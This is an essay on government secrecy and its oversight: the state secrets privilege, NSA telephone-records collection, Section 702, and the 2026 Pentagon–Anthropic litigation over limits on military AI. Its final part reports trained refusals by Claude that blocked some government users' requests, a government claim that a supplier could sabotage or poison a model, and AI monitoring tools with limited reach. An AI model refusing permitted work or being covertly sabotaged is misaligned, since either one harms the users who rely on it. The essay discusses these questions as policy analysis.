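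Privilege claims might be more reliable than the average classified document because a department head has to approve each one, but the record gives only limited reassurance. Gorsuch cites figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that the government invoked the privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021. The rate rose from 0.8 to about 2.3 times a year, though the attacks of September 2001 also led to more secret operations for people to sue over. Gorsuch also cites the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which the Supreme Court allowed partly because of a military report that officials knew contained false information.

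### Why an untested claim usually succeeds

A judge can doubt the government and still have good reason to accept its claim. Suppose she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that releasing a document would do serious harm, which she values at 100, and that withholding it would certainly do an injustice that she values at 4. The expected harm from release is

0.05 × 100 = 5

so she withholds the document, although she thinks it is probably harmless. Reading it would help if she could recognise a dangerous passage, because nineteen times out of twenty she would find none and could release it. But if the government says that the danger lies in how the document fits with others she hasn't seen, reading it may leave her estimate unchanged.

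A judge also takes a greater personal risk by releasing a real secret than by accepting a false claim of secrecy. The damage from a release may become public within days, and officials will blame her for it, but probably nobody will find out about a false claim. The one in *Reynolds* was discovered after 47 years, and only because a victim's daughter happened to look into the crash.

The judge also hears the details from only one side. A lawyer who can't see the document can't point out that a fact in it is already public or that the official has exaggerated. The secret surveillance court has the same weakness. Records of how the government tests AI models would also be harder for most judges to assess than a report on an engine fire.

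### Making judges less dependent on the government's word

The simplest remedy is for judges to read the documents. In 2014, during a lawsuit about the government's "no fly" list, Judge Anthony Trenga ordered officials to show him the papers they said were privileged. They resisted, then complied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* reports that he refused to dismiss the suit after reading them. One case can't show how often this would happen, but it shows that reading the documents can lead a judge to a different conclusion than the sworn claim alone. In *Reynolds*, any judge who read the report would have noticed the maintenance findings, even without knowing anything about electronics.

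Redaction would let the judge act on what she found. Officials can black out names and technical details, write an unclassified summary, or use code names, as the CIA's contractors did. This works well when the secret is incidental to the dispute, as the electronic equipment was in the widows' case, but it is little help to someone like Restis if the secret was the government's connection to the case.

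Lawyers with security clearances could supply the missing argument. Congress has created procedures for handling classified evidence in criminal trials, and courts have sometimes appointed cleared experts to summarise secret files. Horn asked Lamberth to adapt the criminal procedures for his suit, but the judge thought they would make the privilege less than absolute. Cleared lawyers would also depend on the executive for their clearances and might be unable to discuss the evidence with their clients.

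None of these measures would have been necessary to compensate the widows. Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers, argues in a book described by the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* that the Supreme Court could simply have upheld their award. The government would have kept its report and paid the damages. It already faces a similar choice in criminal trials, where it may have to let a defendant go free if it withholds evidence he needs. Vinson rejected the comparison because the government had not chosen to bring the widows' case. Another objection is that people could invent claims about secret programmes and win whenever the government refused to answer. Requiring some independent evidence first, such as the plane crash and engine fire in the widows' case, would reduce that risk.

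Congress could require such measures. Fisher's testimony, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, supported a bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter that would have set procedures for the courts, but Congress did not pass it. *Fazaga* implies that any new law would have to mention the privilege clearly. Even that might not be enough, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the privilege comes from judge-made law, which Congress can change, or from the president's constitutional powers. *State Secrets Sidestep* lists this among the main questions the 2022 rulings left unanswered.

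Time limits would help the person who sues less than the other remedies would, because most secrets lose their value only after the case is over. They would have more effect on officials, who might describe a document more carefully if they expected someone to read it in ten or twenty years. The families in *Herring* already had the document but had no way to use it, so a time limit would need to come with a right to reopen the case when the released evidence shows that the government would probably have lost.

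## The NSA's secret collection of telephone records

The widows in *Reynolds* knew that the Air Force had an accident report, but Americans who sent telegrams abroad between 1945 and 1975 did not know that telegraph companies were giving copies to the government. The copies went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and to its predecessors. Americans found out from a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War.

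### The bargain after the Church Committee

No judge had approved the telegram programme. In its last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The agency also searched international communications for the names of roughly 1,200 Americans on watch lists, including civil rights leaders and antiwar protesters. The Church Committee reported that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. These abuses happened under presidents of both parties.

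Congress could have asked about this earlier but had rarely tried. Leverett Saltonstall, a senator who helped supervise the CIA, said in 1956 that there were subjects he would rather not know about. Church thought such ignorance was dangerous. He warned in a 1975 television interview that if a dictator ever took charge, the NSA's technology would leave Americans with "no way to fight back".

The reforms that followed let the agencies keep their secrets but gave Congress and the courts a larger role in overseeing them. The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees, which the executive has to keep informed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required officials to get an order from a new surveillance court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice picks the court's members from sitting federal judges, and they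 usually hear only from the government's lawyers.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected just 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, so critics called it a rubber stamp. That figure makes the judges look more compliant than they were, because they often had applications changed before ruling. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions and objections led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the cases it received.

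### How almost every call became "relevant"

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk on his own authority. In May 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to approve the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Section 215 let the FBI demand business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The FBI might ordinarily use it to get a suspect's hotel bill.

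The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown associates only by searching everybody's records, and could not tell in advance which records would matter. A judge accepted this argument, and the court renewed the order about every 90 days. The court did not write a full opinion explaining its reading of "relevant" until August 2013, more than seven years after the judge's decision.

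The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that people have no constitutional right to keep the numbers they dial private from the government, though that case concerned one robbery suspect's phone. The NSA never had records of quite every call, and officials told the Washington Post that its share had fallen below 30 per cent by 2014, largely because people had switched to mobile phones.

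An analyst could search the database only for a number that he had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. He could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people in turn. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step would reach

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875

numbers. The NSA searched for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but at that rate 300 searches could take in about 127 million. The real total would be smaller, because many people call the same banks and pizzerias. Human analysts could study only a little of this, a limit that AI analysis of bulk data would loosen.

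In January 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been breaking the rule on searches. The agency had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For about the next six months, he made the agency get permission for individual searches.

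Walton took the violations seriously, but he learned of them more than two and a half years after the court first approved the programme, and only because government lawyers reported them. The judges had relied on the NSA's description of its own system, and the NSA later conceded that no one at the agency had fully understood how the system worked.

### What Congress knew and what it could say

The intelligence committees knew about the programme. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department wrote classified papers describing the bulk collection for other members to read in a secure room. But the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the 2011 paper on to the rest of the House. Dozens of newly elected members voted without a chance to read it, although the committee did offer briefings.

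Members of Congress who read the papers could not discuss them with voters or with most of their own staff. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could only hint at what he knew, saying in 2011 that when Americans discovered how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

In a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly". Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards, but he let it stand. After the truth came out, he first called it the "least untruthful" reply he could give in public. He then apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer, saying he had been thinking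 of a different programme, and was never prosecuted.

Wyden knew that the answer was false but could not lawfully say so. In Bovens's terms for accountability, the committee had the facts, but its members could not use them in a public argument, where they could have made an official face consequences for misleading them.

The programme also fails the test of second-order publicity. The government hid the policy itself, when it could have admitted that it collected everybody's records and hidden only which numbers it was searching for. The text of the Patriot Act was public, but only people with clearances could know what the word "relevant" in it had come to mean. USA Today had reported in May 2006 that phone companies were giving the NSA call records, so readers had some warning. But officials would not confirm the report, and a judge cited the state secrets privilege in dismissing one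 of the lawsuits that followed.

### Suing over surveillance that nobody could prove

The Supreme Court made such suits even harder in February 2013. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, a 2008 addition to the surveillance law. Section 702 lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The surveillance court approves the general rules once a year. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the NSA gets the American's messages too.

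The plaintiffs often talked to the kinds of foreigners the NSA was likely to target. The justices ruled five to four that this was not enough, because the plaintiffs had to show that interception was "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would have to happen first, including the NSA targeting their contacts and using Section 702 to do it. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the interception was about as likely as most future events that courts are willing to consider. The plaintiffs could have settled the matter only with records the government was keeping secret.

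Justice Alito said Section 702 would not escape review entirely, because prosecutors who used evidence from it would have to tell the defendant, who could then challenge the law. The government's lawyer had told the Court the same. But prosecutors had not been giving this notice when the surveillance had only led them to other evidence. The Justice Department changed its practice and gave its first such notice in October 2013.

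### Snowden and the lawful alternatives

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a surveillance court order that required a Verizon company to give the NSA all its customers' call records every day. The order came from a large collection of the agency's files that Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA in Hawaii, had given to journalists. Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and with two offences under the Espionage Act, under which a defendant cannot argue that a disclosure served the public. He ended up in Russia, where he has lived since.

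Critics say that Edward Snowden should have complained through lawful channels. Intelligence employees could take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional committees. But contractors like him had little legal protection against being punished for it until Congress gave them more in 2018. The earlier case of Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, was also discouraging. Drake had raised concerns about waste and illegal surveillance with inspectors general and congressional committees before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, then dropped them all in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

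Better whistleblower protection would not have solved Snowden's main problem, which was that his complaint would have gone to people who had already accepted the programme. The committees knew about the phone records, and the court had approved their collection. They might have acted on a report that the NSA had broken the rules, but Snowden objected to what the rules allowed.

Leaking is a dangerous remedy because one person decides what everyone else will learn, and nobody can reverse the decision. It is easiest to defend as a last resort, when the leaker reveals a policy that the public could not otherwise debate and discloses only what that debate requires. The Verizon order fits this description well, but many of Snowden's other files, which dealt with spying on foreign governments, do not.

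Clapper called the leaks the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. He said they had led terrorists to change how they communicated and had caused commercial encryption to spread about seven years sooner than expected, though stronger encryption also protects ordinary people from criminals. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported that Snowden had taken some 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. The detailed damage assessments remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the leaks did. Most of the harm that officials describe comes from other files, and little from the news that the NSA kept domestic phone records.

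### What the phone records were worth

Two independent groups with access to classified files examined the programme. One of them, a panel appointed by President Obama, concluded in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have got what they needed in time with ordinary orders.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the commission on the September 2001 attacks recommended a watchdog for civil liberties. No more than three of its five members can come from one party. In January 2014 the board went further, reporting that it could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin who had sent money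 to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI could have found him by other means.

A majority of three also concluded that the programme was illegal, because the records weren't connected to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and because Section 215 allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The two dissenters accepted the legal argument that judges had approved. They also thought that counting past successes undervalued the programme, since it might matter greatly in a future emergency and could quickly show that a foreign plot had no American branch. This is a reasonable case for keeping some way to trace calls quickly, but it doesn't show that the government had to hold everyone's records itself.

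In 2020, an appeals court cast more doubt on the programme's best example, the Moalin case. It upheld Moalin's conviction, but after reading the secret file it wrote that officials' public statements about the role of the phone records were inconsistent with its contents.

### The defence that all three branches had agreed

Obama responded to the disclosures by saying that Congress had authorised the programme and judges were supervising it. By July 2013, fourteen judges of the surveillance court had approved it 34 times. Many people had checked the programme, and it was not a rogue operation like the telegram collection. No reviewer found that the NSA had used the phone records against political opponents, as the agencies of the Church era might have done.

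The approvals were not independent of each other, which weakens this defence. The judges heard only the government's side, and later judges followed earlier ones. The government then argued that Congress had endorsed the court's reading of Section 215 by renewing it, though voters and many members of Congress did not know what that reading was.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the government in *ACLU v. Clapper*, holding that "relevant" could not cover a store of records that the government might want to search one day, and that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that had received no public debate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could bring the case because it was a Verizon customer and now had the leaked order to prove that the NSA collected its records, the kind of proof that the plaintiffs in *Amnesty* had lacked.

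Congress did not change the law immediately after the program became public. In July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to stop the collection, by 217 votes to 205. But opponents let Section 215 lapse on 1 June 2015, and the next day Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could get them only for specific numbers and their contacts up to two steps away. The Act also required the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers for new legal questions, and the government to publish significant rulings as far as secrecy allowed.

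Under the replacement system, the NSA still received 534 million records in 2017, many of them duplicates, from orders aimed at 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under that system because companies had sent records it had no right to hold. Officials had called the power to collect phone records vital in 2013, but the NSA shut the system down in early 2019, and Congress let the underlying power expire in 2020.

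### A watchdog with one member

The oversight board can read classified files and publish what it finds, but it needs three members to do most of its work. It lost that quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its Democratic members. The Record reported that the board, with only the Republican Beth Williams left, could not open or close projects, though staff could continue those already approved. The board had worked without a quorum for long periods before, but not because a president had dismissed members who oversaw his administration.

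Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Walton, the judge who had rebuked the NSA in 2009, ruled that Trump needed a good reason to remove them and ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court then paused the appeal to wait for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission.

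The Supreme Court sided with the president and overturned the precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The two men could still argue that the board is different because it advises and investigates but does not regulate anyone. The appeals court had not ruled by 13 November 2026, when James urged it to protect the board (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

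The board's staff published a *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire. The report found that Section 702 was highly valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. According to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026), 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 drew on information collected under Section 702. That figure does not measure how often the agencies could have learned the same things another way.

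The main dispute is over the FBI's warrantless searches of the stored messages for Americans' names, numbers or email addresses. The bureau has admitted improper searches for people linked to the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports more than 57,000 searches for Americans in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The staff report warned that the fall might mean agents were too hesitant and could miss threats.

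In 2023 a majority of the full board recommended requiring court approval for such searches, but Williams dissented. Her staff may be right about the reforms, and a spokesperson told Nextgov that the work followed rules the full board adopted in 2024. But the public cannot read the files and has to rely on the board, and one reason to trust the board is that its members disagree with each other. A president who can choose which members remain can remove that reason without changing the law.

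### Congress and Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 has an expiry date, so Congress regularly has to decide whether to keep it. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searching the collected data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote, and Congress renewed the power for two years. That renewal ran out on 20 April 2026.

Republican leaders first tried to pass a five-year renewal, then the 18-month one that Trump wanted. Both votes failed, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill did not require a warrant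 for these searches. The Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the two chambers agreed on another short extension, to 12 June.

A three-year deal to renew Section 702 seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. According to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law because they feared Pulte would use it against Trump's critics. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against an extension, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. DeCamp (2026), in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, counted seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans opposed. The law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

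The surveillance continued because the surveillance court had already approved another year of collection, and such approvals stay in force after the law expires. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told NPR that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress had no good reason to accept any risk at all. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy protections, thought the court would quickly overrule a company that resisted.

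Members of Congress could therefore withhold their consent without causing an immediate loss of intelligence, which made it easier to hold out for reforms. But this also meant that withholding consent had not stopped the surveillance. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported little urgency to act.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, but the party is divided over Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the party's senior members on the intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new members arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, which few members like to oppose. Wyden is holding out for major reforms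 and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them. Without a new law, the court orders that allow the collection to continue will expire on 17 March 2027.

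## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI

The NSA's phone-records system was ordinary software, but nobody at the agency fully understood it. AI is even harder to understand, because even its developers often can't tell why a model gave a particular answer. Ashley Deeks calls the use of such AI by secretive agencies a "double black box", because the public can't see what the agencies do and the agencies themselves don't know why their AI recommended it.

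This makes oversight harder for everyone who does it on the public's behalf. A military lawyer who reviews a strike beforehand needs to know how often the system picks the wrong target, and tests in one country may not predict its errors in another. An inspector general who investigates afterwards can recover what an officer typed and what the model answered, but the model's explanation of its answer may be wrong. Congressional committees rely on the Pentagon for their facts, and secrecy rules stop them from showing those facts to most independent engineers. Courts can act only when somebody sues, and people singled out for surveillance by an algorithm rarely find out.

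The company that built the AI is another possible check, because it knows the model better than the agency does and can refuse to sell it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused some of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. The government responded by trying to stop federal agencies and military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

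Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

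National security agencies used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine identifies a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It couldn't see what officials asked Claude Gov to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. The military, meanwhile, couldn't see how Claude reached its answers.

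In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

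### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

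Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

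Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the formal justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here", but the negotiations failed.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, Section 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified networks, according to Lawfare. The second, Section 4713, dates from 2018 and is worded more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under Section 4713.

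### Two courts and two answers

The courts disagreed from the start. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran.

The final rulings came within a month of each other. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

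| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | The exclusion under Section 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
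| Evidence | A "slim" record and apparently pretextual reasons | "Ample support" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government |

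Lin compared the government's claims with its evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The company gave sworn evidence that it couldn't, and the government produced nothing to contradict it. By the summer, government lawyers had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. Only the Pentagon's lack of trust distinguished Anthropic, and Michael's memo attributed this partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

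Lin could make this comparison because the government had filed its entire administrative record publicly, whereas the justices in *Reynolds* never read the accident report. The Pentagon did not need the state secrets privilege because its case depended on a prediction about a supplier rather than a secret.

In the D.C. Circuit majority's view, the Pentagon had been left unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, and the court did not need to find that Anthropic was a saboteur. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority saw it as the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary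 of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The incidents look less serious in Lin's order. One set of refusals happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Still, a military buyer can stop buying a product before it fails in battle. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could use the designation to do so.

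Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling because she disagreed with the majority about the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Katsas worried at the same hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

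In this case, the opacity of AI strengthened the government's position, because nobody can prove that a large model has no hidden flaw, just as no judge can prove that a harmless-looking fact would be useless to a spy. This argument could justify excluding any AI supplier, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but not the opposite conclusions about free speech. The government reasonably argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that it acted only when he refused the contract. Lin replied that the same limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but it does not explain well why a military contractor should be forbidden to deal with Anthropic on civilian work. The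 government conceded to Lin that no law authorised that ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

The courts also saw the timing differently. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on 4 March but did not get Hegseth's formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The majority considered this to be prompt enough.

Under the two rulings, the government could not enforce the wider bans, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors did for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former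 security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

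### What Congress knew

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell the relevant committees of Congress which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters in which he stated that no such measures were reasonably available but did not discuss any. Lin ruled that this broke the law. Congress was what Bovens calls a forum, with a right to an explanation, but Lin noted that it had not asked for more information.

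The committees also knew little about how the military used AI in combat, and their leaders were unsure what part it had played in the strikes on Iran. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Whether that assurance is meaningful depends on how long the humans had for each decision. In a hypothetical case, an officer who had to approve 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each, which might be too little to notice that a building was a school. A committee would need the real figures to judge whether human control meant anything.

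The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither requirement clearly covers a language model that helps people choose targets, because such a model doesn't fire weapons itself.

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with other companies to use their AI on classified networks, while Anthropic was still in court. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter about military AI in July, but a single senator can't compel an answer. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill, which has no force until Congress passes it.

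### Should a company be able to say no?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and there is a serious democratic argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Amodei. A company's principles can also change with its owners. An AI company that could decide which lawful operations its customers carried out would hold some of the power that Davidson and colleagues fear its chief executive might seize.

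Soldiers also need to know beforehand what their equipment will do. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If he described the proposal accurately, it was a bad one, because an officer under attack may not have time to phone a company. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

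But refusing to sell is different from having a veto. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. A supplier can veto an operation only if the military has no substitute, or if the product fails when it is too late to get one. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks could cause such a failure, even if Anthropic cannot interfere remotely. The usual remedy is to test the model first, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each version of Claude before using it, though they could test only the situations they had thought of.

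The majority's reasoning could hinder some proposed safeguards against an AI-enabled coup, which rely on contract terms and on military AI that refuses illegal orders. Under the broad reading of Section 4713, a supplier that trained its AI to refuse such orders without the Pentagon's agreement might count as a supply-chain risk. A company then couldn't install the safeguard on its own, and Congress or the Pentagon would have to require it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

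### How much "lawful" protects

The Pentagon would rely on the law instead of limits set by companies. Elected representatives write the law, and it applies to every supplier. This is a good alternative if the law covers the use in question and someone can check that officials obey it.

Surveillance law meets neither condition very well, as the secret reading of "relevant" in the Patriot Act showed. An official who wanted to analyse Americans' data with AI would probably ask an agency lawyer whether it was legal, and the lawyer's answer might also be secret. Everyone involved could believe the use was lawful.

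AI also removes a practical limit that lawmakers could once take for granted. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to study a person's messages, movements and purchases, and works 2,000 hours a year. Studying 330 million people would take

330,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 165,000 analysts

for a year. If AI could do the same work for ten cents a person, it would cost $33 million. These figures are invented, but they show how surveillance could become affordable without any change in the law. Many American privacy rules restrict how the government collects information, and do much less to restrict how it analyses information that it already holds or can buy.

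There is even less law on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The laws of war still require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but an investigator may need secret records to find out why a machine failed to.

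One reply is that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company has no right to do so through a contract. This is correct in principle, and a law would bind every supplier and every administration, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only its own customers. But Congress can't easily regulate uses it doesn't know about, and the struggle over Section 702 suggests that regulating even known uses can take many years.

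A more damaging objection to Anthropic's position is that secrecy defeats contractual limits as well as legal ones. The company had no way to discover whether an agency was using Claude for mass surveillance. An explicit prohibition might still have helped people inside the government by giving agency lawyers a clearer reason to say no than a disputed reading of an old law, and by giving whistleblowers a definite rule to cite.

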